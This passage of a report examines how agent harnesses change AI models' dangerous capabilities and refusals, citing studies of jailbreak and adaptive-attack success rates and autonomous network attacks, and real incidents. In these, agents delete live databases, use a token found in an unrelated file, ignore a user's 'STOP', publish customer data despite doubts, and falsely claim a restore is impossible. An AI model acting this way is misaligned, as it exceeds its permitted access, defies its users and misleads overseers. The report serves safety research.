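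AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might therefore be harder to attack. These conditions matter less for comparing the models if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages. AISI's result shows that a newer model can succeed where an older one fails completely, but not that GPT-5.6 Sol would also have failed in a harness like Incalmo with procedures suited to this network.

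Progress since the spring supports the same conclusion. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. Eight months after The Last Ones was first finished, the Astra models got into a hardened network on every attempt.

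Short tests can fail to show the gains from a better model as well as those from a better harness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on individual tasks in simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on tasks about avoiding detection, compared with 51%. Lin and colleagues found that harnesses made no clear difference on Cybench but a large one on the university network. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, so AISI's result may not carry over to every well-defended system.

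### The size of the effect, and a test of the trend

The effect of a better harness therefore ranges from no gain, or even worse results, to a roughly twelvefold increase in successful attacks. The gain is largest when the task is long and the harness supplies something the model lacks, such as a way to run commands, a record of its earlier reasoning, or expert procedures. A product maker can then bring out dangerous abilities that the model provider's tests missed. However, the experiments cover only the lowest level of harm, a severe loss to one company, which is what an intruder in its network would typically cause. None of them measured harm to many people at once, and real attackers may do better or worse than an agent in a simulation.

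Evidence is mixed on whether harnesses add less as models improve. Strong models gain less from elaborate planning software, and they now write some of their own tools. But AISI found that newer models gain more than older ones from a larger token budget. In Rodionov's experiments, practice games made GPT-5.5 agents worse at a maze but helped the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at one of its two reasoning settings. As models improve, a harness that tells the model how to work may therefore add less, while one that gives it more time, memory or access may add more.

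An experiment could settle much of this by crossing an old and a new model with an old and a new harness on the same dangerous tasks. If S(model, harness) is the success rate, the two gains to compare are

gain for the old model = S(old, new) − S(old, old)

gain for the new model = S(new, new) − S(new, old)

If the better harness helps the new model clearly less than the old one, better models are making harnesses less important, as the inheritance view predicts. If it helps the new model as much or more, product makers will go on adding danger that tests in older harnesses miss. The tasks have to be hard enough that the new model scores below 100% in the old harness, so that there is room for a gain. All four combinations also need the same token budget, or the results will mix the effect of a better harness with that of a longer run. Refusals need separate treatment, since a harness can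 change whether a model attempts a task as well as how well it does. In the study by Lin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 refused the job in Claude Code but did it in ARTEMIS.

About 90 attempts for each combination, spread over several networks, would usually be enough to detect a 30-point difference between the two gains. The computing would be affordable: if each of the 360 attempts cost $168, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median success on Zero Energy did, the total would be about $60,000. Building the networks would cost more. The researchers would also need the providers' cooperation, because safeguards on OpenAI's public interface stopped Singer and colleagues from testing its newer models.

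The new harness should also be built by people outside the provider, after the provider has finished its own tests. The difference between their result and the provider's would measure how much danger the provider had missed. Davidson and colleagues propose that providers allow for missed danger with a "safety buffer", adding protections before a model's measured abilities reach a dangerous level. Providers currently have to guess how large that buffer should be.

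## Whether a model's safety training survives inside a product

Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and most tests of this training use the model without tools or a harness. The inheritance view relies on these tests to show that a model is well-behaved. But Claude Sonnet 4 carried out a network attack in ARTEMIS that it refused to carry out in Claude Code. If putting a model in a product often weakens its refusals, a product maker can make the model more dangerous without making it more capable.

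Researchers began to measure this in 2024. *AgentHarm* (2024) tests whether agents will attempt harmful tasks that take several tool calls, and how well they do them. The same year, Kumar and colleagues compared GPT-4o in chat with a browser agent built on it. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the model complied with 12% of harmful requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent, or 100% when the researchers combined several attacks. In *SAFEARENA* (2025), Tur, Meade and colleagues gave web agents 250 harmful tasks on copies of four kinds of website, including a forum and a shop, and the GPT-4o agent completed 34.7% of them. Results for newer models and harnesses are more mixed.

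### Harmful requests in five science harnesses

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put four GPT models into five harnesses built for chemistry and biology research. They gave every combination, and each bare model, the same 50 requests for ways to make a chemical compound more harmful. They sent the requests plainly and also used several attacks, including an adaptive one that changes in response to the model's answers. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded for the oldest and newest of the four models:

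| Harness | GPT-5.2, plain | GPT-5.2, adaptive | GPT-6-Luna, plain | GPT-6-Luna, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 56% | 4% | 2% |
| STELLA | 2% | 62% | 2% | 30% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 36% | 2% | 24% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 76% | 4% | 26% |
| Biomni | 24% | 76% | 4% | 28% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 58% | 4% | 8% |

A plain request counted as a success if any of three tries produced a harmful answer. On single tries, DrugAgent still raised GPT-5.2's rate of harmful answers from 1.3% to 50% without changing the model's weights.

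Harnesses that weakened GPT-5.2's refusals didn't always make it better at science. On 50 difficult science questions, the bare model scored 62%. It scored 76% in STELLA, which left its refusals of plain requests almost intact, and 28% in DrugAgent, which removed most of them. A product can therefore make a model more capable with little loss of safety, or it can reduce both. DrugAgent's low score suggests that some of its harmful answers were wrong. Three AI judges, all running GPT-5.5, decided which answers were harmful, and no chemist checked whether those answers would work. The requests were for more toxic or corrosive compounds, which fall far short of a weapon that could kill 50 people.

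For GPT-6-Luna, no harness raised the success rate on plain requests. But the adaptive attack succeeded on one request against the bare model and on 4 to 15 inside the harnesses, depending on the harness. The rise to 4 could be chance, but the rises to 12 or more are too large for that. GPT-5.5 had the largest rises, from 2% to between 38% and 60%.

These adaptive results may exaggerate the harnesses' effect. Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once per combination, because of its cost, and it worked surprisingly poorly on some bare models. A simple, fixed rewording of the requests succeeded 26% of the time against bare GPT-5.5 and 16% against bare GPT-6-Luna, where the adaptive attack succeeded 2% of the time. An attacker who could choose the best single method would therefore gain less from a harness than the table suggests. For GPT-5.5, the success rate would still rise substantially,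 from 26% to 60%. For GPT-6-Luna, it would rise from 16% to 30%, a difference that could be due to chance with 50 requests.

### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

The science agents were judged on what they wrote, but many products also let a model act. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether a refusal in chat carries over to tool calls. They wrote 384 matched sets of harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each set expressed the same aim in chat, with tools available, and with tools plus extra pressure to comply. Their main measure looks only at requests that the model refused in chat:

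conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) / (all requests refused in chat)

Across five open-weight models with tools and no extra pressure, this ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Fixed rules determined which tool calls counted as unsafe, such as a payment without the required approval. They flagged at most 3.4% of harmless runs, so false alarms explain little of the result. An AI classifier judged the chat refusals.

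Some of the gap may come from wording, because the tool-use versions of the requests named particular tools and the chat versions didn't. The low figure for Command R is also not very reassuring, since the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found a similar pattern in six more capable models across 17,420 test results. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of the harmful tests, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool calls at all in 74% of these tests. When the models did call a tool, all six avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. This comparison is harsh, since any use of a data tool was forbidden in most of the scenarios. Still, it suggests that much of Claude's lead came from not calling tools,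 even though customers buy agents to use them.

A model can refuse a request in its message and still comply through a tool call in the same session. When its instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79% of the tests where its final message was a refusal. A product maker that checked only the messages would have counted these tests as safe.

The product maker's instructions had a large effect. When Cartagena and Teixeira added a few sentences telling the model to check that each action was authorised, GPT-5.2's safe rate rose from 31% to 73%. Sentences encouraging it to use tools freely lowered the rate to 16%. Claude's safe rate varied less, from 74% to 95%. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, a safety reminder reduced conditioned divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

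Cartagena and Teixeira also tried a harness that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' results. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, but the share of tests in which personal data reached the final answer fell by 6 to 31 percentage points. This supports the containment view, since the harness made the product safer without improving the models' behavior.

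### Sixty thousand tests with a small average effect

A much larger experiment seems to show that harnesses hardly matter. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models without a harness and in three different harnesses, and scored 60,112 answers. One harness let the model reason and use simple tools in a loop. Another had a second copy of the model criticise a draft answer. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, sent them to separate copies of the model, and combined the results.

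The loop and the critic each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. The type of harness explained 0.5% of the variation in scores, while the choice of safety test explained 15.1%.

Part of the map-reduce loss occurred because most of the questions were multiple choice, but the harness rarely passed the answer options to the separate copies. When Gringras restored the options on 200 questions, four of the five models regained between 40% and 91% of what they had lost. The harness had dropped information the model needed, as happened with the bookkeeper's agent. This would be a real failure in a product, but it doesn't show that the model had become more willing to do harm.

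Averaging also masked large changes in opposite directions. On the same test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, with the same questions, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points in the map-reduce harness and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. A product maker that relied on the average would have badly misjudged either model.

Gringras's small averages and the large effects in other studies are compatible because they concern different behaviour. Gringras mainly measured social bias, sycophancy and whether models repeat common falsehoods. Only 125 of the 2,617 questions were requests that a model ought to refuse. On those, Llama 4's refusal rate fell from 94.4% to 83.2% in the map-reduce harness. The tools were also harmless. They were a calculator, a text search and a notepad, and models used them in only about a quarter of the tests in the harness that offered them.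 A harness could leave a model's truthfulness almost unchanged and still make it much more willing to carry out a forbidden payment.

### Which part of a harness weakens refusals

In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to 11 models that accept images, with and without tools that could do no damage. The tools could zoom in on a picture, label objects, read text or run code on the image. Every model had a higher rate of failing to refuse when it had the tools, by between 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. An AI judge scored the answers and agreed with people 97% of the time.

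The information from the tools doesn't seem to have caused the failures. When Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture, the average failure rate was 34.2%, compared with 34.0% for the real tool. Showing the model the original request again just before its final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average. This suggests that the request loses some influence as text builds up after it, and that repeating it is an easy partial remedy for product makers.

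Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, came closer to separating the parts of a harness. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm and changed the setting one step at a time for eight open-weight models. Refusal rates for four of them were:

| Setting | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
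| Ordinary chat | 94.1% | 96.8% | 93.5% | 99.8% |
| Agent-style instructions, no tools | 96.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% | 98.1% |
| Tools visible, but told to answer in words | 39.5% | 73.0% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| Tools visible, and told to act | 9.6% | 29.5% | 78.0% | 79.4% |

Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference to how often it refused harmful tasks. Refusals fell when the model could see tools that would do the task, and they usually fell further when its instructions also included a direction to act. Between ordinary chat and the setting with both tools and that direction, refusals fell by 15.5 to 84.4 points across the eight models.

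Rodríguez and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. It still showed that a request was harmful when tools were present, but the signal had to be much stronger before the model refused. If this holds for larger models, providers need to train them to refuse harmful requests when they have tools, rather than teach them again what harm is. But some of the measured drop may come from the scoring, because an AI judge read the chat answers while a program searched the other outputs for tool calls.

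Lee and colleagues' results suggest a different cause: in the Biomni and STELLA harnesses, the instructions or the repeated calls to the model may matter more than the tools. The adaptive attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded 60% of the time with Biomni's tools turned off and 56% of the time with them on. Removing STELLA's external tools or its memory also changed little. Lee and colleagues warn that these trials don't isolate any single component, since STELLA needs its code tool even to produce a final answer. The two studies also measured different outcomes, harmful written answers in one and harmful tool calls in the other, and neither tested the components of a commercial product separately.

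Safety training for chat partly carries over to tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) studied the decision to call a tool in seven open-weight models. Training models on plain-text refusals also made them less likely to start harmful tool calls, at least among the models that kept using tools for harmless work.

### The same model in different coding products

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared real coding harnesses on 212 risky programming tasks. In some tasks the user asks for something harmful, and in others the danger is hidden in material the agent reads. The team ran 11 models in up to five harnesses each, for a total of 86,496 runs. Programs rather than an AI judge checked what had happened, such as whether a secret had reached an outside server.

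Each risky task also had a harmless version. A task counted towards the safety score only if the agent completed the harmless version in all four attempts, and the agent failed the task if it caused harm in any of four risky runs. This prevents an agent from looking safe by doing little, as GPT-5.3 Codex did in *Boiling the Frog*.

GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of the tasks in Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, and on 77.0% in Codex. It completed 96.2% of the harmless counterparts of these tasks in both harnesses, so a difference in ability doesn't explain the gap. Other models varied less. Claude Opus 4.8's rate ranged from 20.9% to 28.7% across four harnesses, and the two weakest models caused harm on at least 81% of tasks in every harness. The choice of model mattered more overall, since rates in Mini-SWE-agent ranged from 19.8% to 97.7%.

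One run shows how a harness's instructions can override a model's caution. Codex's instructions include "keep going until the query is completely resolved", while Mini-SWE-agent has no such instruction. A user asked Kimi K3, running in Codex, to make a company's internal support files downloadable without a login. In its written reasoning, the model noted that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then cited the harness's instructions to work without approval, concluded that "stopping to ask for confirmation isn't really an option", and published the files. In another run with the same instructions, the model stopped. The instructions are a plausible explanation for GLM-5.3's result in Codex, but Feng and colleagues didn't test this by removing them.

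The researchers also turned off the approval steps in Claude Code and Codex, and Codex's built-in sandbox. A customer who left these on would probably see less harm. The study didn't test the models in a plain chat outside any product, so its results show how the products differ from one another but not how much each differs from the model alone.

A harness can change how much harm a model does without changing how often it refuses. *ANCHOR* (2026), an automated audit of command-line agents, found that the tested models refused nothing in either Claude Code or OpenClaw, but several did harm on a larger scale in OpenClaw. GLM-4.5, for example, scored 60.7 for catastrophic risk in Claude Code and 71.0 in OpenClaw. An AI judge assigned these scores, so they measure how harmful the output looked, not what it would have done.

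A harness can also make a model safer. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven open-weight models 400 harmful requests, at the start of a session or after ordinary tasks. After 20 such tasks, the models acted safely 9 to 52 percentage points more often than at the start. Llama 3.1 8B improved most, from 6% to 58%. This complicates Timothy B. Lee's advice to start a new copy of an agent for each job, because a new copy may be at its least cautious. Sun and colleagues suggest having the agent do 5 to 10 routine tasks first.

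### Whether newer models are closing the gap

Defenders of the inheritance view can reply that a model which stops refusing when it gets tools was never well-behaved, and that its provider tested it too narrowly. If so, the remedy is still better training. But defenders who argue this must concede that a provider can't vouch for a product based on chat tests alone, and they should expect the effect of harnesses to shrink as providers train models to work with tools.

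Some results fit that prediction. In Lee and colleagues' study, DrugAgent raised the success rate of plain requests by 70 points for GPT-5.2, 46 for GPT-5.5 and 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna, but did not raise it for GPT-6-Luna. Newer models also did less harm in Feng and colleagues' coding tasks. In Claude Code, the harm rate fell from 52.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 20.9% for Opus 4.8. In Codex, it fell from 73.2% for Qwen3.7-Max to 24.3% for Qwen3.8-Max, but only from 70.4% for GPT-5.5 to 63.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

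The harness can still matter just as much when the rate of harm is lower. Takehi and colleagues' figures show no clear trend between model versions in how much tools increase failed refusals. The increase was 4.5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 for Opus 4.7. It fell from 5.2 to 4.3 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and rose from 2.7 to 10.4 between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6.

GPT-6-Luna's good result on plain requests is also hard to interpret. On its own, the model openly refused only 46% of them, compared with 99% for GPT-5.2. In DrugAgent, GPT-6-Luna openly refused 9%, but harmful answers stayed rare. The model may have declined in ways that the keyword search for refusals missed. Gringras found that scoring refusals by keyword would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. But GPT-6-Luna may also have tried to help and given incomplete or incorrect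 chemistry, in which case a more capable model in the same harness could be dangerous. The four models also didn't improve steadily with each release. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 78% on the science questions, while the older GPT-5.5 scored 88%. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra.

A test of the trend would measure, for each model and harness,

gap = harm rate in the harness − harm rate of the bare model

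and compare it across successive models from the same provider. The gap would have to shrink in several harnesses, under both plain requests and adaptive attacks, before anyone could say that training was solving the problem. The harnesses should be ones that customers use, with their normal approval settings. Programs should check the agents' actions, experts should check a sample of the written answers, and harmless twin tasks should show whether an agent is safe or merely incapable. Removing the instructions, the tools and the loop one at a time would show which of them product makers need to change.

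Such a test would need more requests than the 50 that Lee and colleagues used. If the bare model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, distinguishing a 30-point gap from a 15-point gap takes roughly 140 requests for each combination. Each combination also needs repeat runs, because Liu and Han (*What Does a Harness Buy?*, 2026) found that changing the harness on ordinary coding tasks altered about as many results as running the same harness again. Cartagena and Teixeira spent only about $120 on model fees for more than 17,000 runs, so a small product maker could afford to run tests with plain requests before each release. Adaptive attacks cost more, and the newest model that Lee and colleagues tested had its worst results against them.

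## What agent products have destroyed without an attacker

In the accidents below, people asked for help building software or tidying an inbox, and the agent destroyed their data. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent such accidents, because the requests were harmless. Unlike most experiments, these cases involve real access and real losses. But nobody reran the same task with another model or product, so any claim about what would have prevented an accident is a judgement based on the sequence of events.

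### Replit and the code freeze

Replit sells a platform on which people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying it out and posting about the results. According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system, but the agent deleted the live database, along with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page says the agent reportedly also produced fake data and test results.

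The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version of the database. He tried anyway and the restore worked, according to his post, which LatestLY reproduces. The false message could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on data that still existed.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, and worked on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. With separate databases, the same model could have issued the same command and erased only test data. A more careful model might also have respected the freeze. Fortune doesn't name the model, so outsiders can't check how it behaves elsewhere.

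### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave OpenClaw access to her email. She had practised on a small "toy" inbox, where the agent suggested what to delete and waited for her approval. She then gave it the same instruction for her real inbox. In a post that Willison quotes, she explains that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which shortened the conversation and dropped her instruction to wait.

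Yue sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., the last of which was "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, one of which carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on, according to Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

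Yue's explanation fits how compaction works, but she is the only source for it. TechCrunch reported in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not verify what had happened. Krebs on Security did not report which model she used or whether she got the emails back.

If she is right about the cause, OpenClaw could have saved her emails by keeping the instruction outside the text it shortened, or by requiring her to press a button before each batch of deletions. As with the bookkeeper's agent, a better model could have helped mainly by keeping the instruction in the summary, if the model wrote the summary.

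It is harder to tell why Yue's four messages didn't stop the agent. If the harness passed them on at once, the model ignored a clear order, and a better model might have obeyed. If the harness held them until the agent finished its current work, the model didn't receive them in time. TechCrunch reports that other users suggested the exact wording that would have stopped the agent, so OpenClaw may have had a stop command that she didn't know about.

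### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The best-documented accident happened on April 24, 2026, and both the customer and its hosting company published accounts of it. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened when the coding product Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing:

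1. The agent found that some login details didn't match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.
3. To do so it looked for a token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its job.
4. It sent Railway a single command. The volume held the live database, and the backups that PocketOS relied on disappeared with it.

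The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation.

Crane says that the agent used a Railway token, which PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says that it was a Railway token, with access to everything in the customer's account. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says instead that the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Crane's account is better supported, because he published the command itself, which went to Railway's servers with a token attached.

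Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the token creation process didn't make that option obvious. PocketOS did not know that a token for managing domains could also erase its data.

The next day, a Saturday, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports a 30-hour outage and says the company recovered its data two days later. Abdelwahab says Railway recovered all of it, and Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery.

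That recovery was partly luck. Another Railway customer had lost a volume on April 13, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* an employee explained that a particular command deleted data permanently. PocketOS's agent later used the same command. In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data from inside a database asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS got. Someone replied that the case was very different because PocketOS's agent had deleted a whole volume, which Railway could restore from a snapshot. If the agent had emptied the database instead, the snapshot might not have helped.

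Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume, because the model wrote it afterwards and such text may not describe how the model arrived at the earlier command. One of the rules the agent quoted was also narrower than Crane suggests. It prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume doesn't involve git.

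Crane expected people to say he should have used a better model, so he stresses that he was using Anthropic's most capable one at the time. That objection has since become more reasonable. In the coding tests by Feng and colleagues, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 caused harm on far fewer risky tasks than Opus 4.6, so a better model would probably make such a deletion less likely. But changes at Railway could have protected PocketOS whatever the model did. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website recoverable for 48 hours, and after the accident it applied the same delay to deletion commands sent by programs.

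### Two disputed causes

In December 2025 a cost-management service at AWS failed for 13 hours. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Reuters, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon publicly blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the failure affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted the company about it. The Decoder reports that Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved".

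Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's can both be true. Kiro deleted the environment, but it could do so only because the engineer's permissions were too broad. As Amazon says, any tool could do the same with such permissions, but an ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody has written it to do so, whereas an agent can choose deletion as a way of fixing something else. Amazon responded by requiring a second person's review before anyone gets access to live systems, which would help whatever model an agent uses.

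The newspaper also reported a second outage linked to AI, though Amazon denies that it affected AWS. Neither outage was close to the worst that AWS suffered that year. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a copy of the Financial Times story, compares them with a 15-hour outage in October 2025 that took ChatGPT and other services offline. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, so conventional software with wide access had done much more damage than Kiro.

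The other disputed case probably didn't involve an agent. On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its premiere. Its sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The newspaper reported that hundreds of days of work were lost, according to Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026). The broadcaster's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed human error and a failed backup. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that her comments did not quite rule out a role for AI.

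Five days later, Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and found no AI involvement. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but the evidence that an agent was responsible comes from a newspaper's unnamed sources, who identified neither the agent nor its model. The case should therefore not count as an agent accident. The raw footage survived, so editors could re-edit the season, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. As at PocketOS, the extent of the damage depended as much on the backup as on who or what deleted the files.

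### When one company makes both the model and the product

Similar accidents have happened with products whose maker also trained the model, which is some evidence against blaming them on product makers' poor understanding of other companies' models. In September 2026 a developer wrote that Claude Code, which Anthropic builds around its own models, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The evidence is thin, because TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

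A case from July 2026 has a clearer cause. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The developer was using a mode called Ultracode, apparently in Anthropic's own software. The agent ran a command that compares two database designs and needs a scratch database to empty first, but it gave the command the address of the live database. The command emptied all 22 tables, including users and reviews, and began to rebuild them from an outdated design that lacked two of the tables. Backups restored only part of the content.

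Google's Gemini CLI, another agent from a company that trains its own models, deleted a user's files in July 2025 while he was trying it out, as the blogger Jack Vanlightly recounts. So this kind of accident can happen even when a company builds an agent on its own model. Building on another company's model could still make such accidents more common, but we can't tell from three cases, because nobody has published comparable figures on how often people use each kind of product.

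### Would another product or another model have prevented it?

Applying the two comparisons to each case gives these answers:

| Case | Another product, or narrower access | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, with a separate test database | Possibly, if it respected the freeze |
| Yue's inbox | Yes, with approval that the harness enforced | Unlikely once the instruction was gone |
| PocketOS | Yes, with a narrower token | Possibly, if it asked before deleting |
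| AWS cost service | Yes, with narrower permissions | Possibly, if it chose a smaller repair |
| Claude Code's 48,218 files | Probably, with a sandbox that held only a copy | Unknown, because the cause is unclear |
| Swedish television season | A working backup would have prevented the loss | No, if TV4 is right |

The answers about products are more certain because withholding a permission blocks a bad command from any model, while using a better model only makes that command less likely.

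The model still shares the blame. Defenders of the inheritance view can point out that it produced a plan to search unrelated files for a password and use it to delete storage, which a sensible engineer at PocketOS would not have done. Most people with similar access never do anything of the kind. But the accidents show that serious harm doesn't require competent planning. At PocketOS one wrong command was enough, and it came from one of the best models on sale.

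Sometimes the product's own safeguard fails. Crane describes a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a "critical bug" in the part of the software that should have restricted the agent. The model also failed to follow the user's instruction, but the restriction existed so that users wouldn't have to rely on the model.

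Most of the remedies are standard practice: separate test systems, narrow permissions, delayed deletion and backups stored elsewhere. This gives some support to people who consider these harms ordinary, but companies adopted these decades-old methods only after an accident. An agent finds gaps in these protections faster than a person would, because it tries more commands and may search files that a person would have no reason to open.

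### Lives, health and large sums

None of the cases above killed or injured anyone, and neither did any of the examples in the largest collection of such accidents, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a report from the security company Cyera. The report includes robotaxis that stopped in large numbers and stranded their passengers, but a robotaxi isn't an agent product in the sense used here. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 wasn't one either.

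The financial losses are also small compared with a catastrophe. Halamish and Tokarev describe three bills of $47,000 each, all from agents stuck in loops. One agent made 2.3 million requests to a paid service in a weekend. Because the amounts are identical, some of these may be the same event retold. Halamish and Tokarev also mention a trading agent running GPT-5 that lost 62% of its capital in 17 days, but they don't say how much capital it had. Crane mentions a $57,000 loss from a deleted system for managing website content, the largest dollar figure in either account. SB 53's threshold of $1 billion is about 17,500 times as large, and Knight Capital's trading software lost about 8,000 times as much in 45 minutes.

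The collection's largest figure for people affected is 3.7 million customer records, which a chatbot service for the American retailer Sears left exposed. Halamish and Tokarev describe the records as being in a database or interface that was open to the public. That is an ordinary configuration error, and it could have happened without any action by the chatbot.

An absence of reported deaths is fairly good evidence that deaths have been rare, because journalists would be eager to cover one. But news reports would miss cases in which nobody traced the harm to an agent, such as harm from a wrong entry in a medical record. The evidence on financial losses is weaker, because companies have good reasons to keep quiet about them and many published cases don't give a figure. Crane, for example, doesn't say how much the accident cost PocketOS or its customers.

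The known accidents therefore reach the lowest of the three levels of harm, a severe loss to one person or organisation. PocketOS comes closest to the next level, because a single deletion disrupted many rental firms that had never used the agent. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agents Cause Data Loss and Operational Disruption* also describes an OpenClaw update that caused widespread outages in connected applications, which suggests a common-cause failure. But that entry, like the monitor's entry on Manus, is an AI-written summary of press articles, and it does not give the number of users or the amount lost.

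### What the incident counts measure

Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. They verified 344 cases of damage involving agents, and in 188 of them the agent harmed an organisation without any outside attacker. They sorted the cases by type:

| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Systems out of service, including vehicles | 30 |
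| Hidden errors, such as invented records | 23 |
| Money lost or wasted | 19 |
| Excessive access or bypassed safeguards | 59 |
| Exposed data or passwords | 22 |

These add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records before people reviewed the results. Some details are out of date or wrong. A month after Railway recovered PocketOS's database, the report still described some of the data as permanently lost. Cyera sells a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if companies worry about agents. This gives it little reason to leave out doubtful cases, though it doesn't make the cases false.

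The number of incidents in the AI Incident Database doesn't show how often agents destroy things, because it includes every kind of harm involving AI. The database lists Replit as incident 1152 and PocketOS, on its *Railway API* page, as incident 1469. If it numbers incidents in order, it added about 317 in the nine months between the two.

The OECD's monitor counts press stories, and the incidents it records vary greatly in size. It counts Yue's inbox as one incident, and also counts as one the whole set of OpenClaw malfunctions that affected an unknown number of people and organisations. The total number of incidents therefore has no clear meaning.

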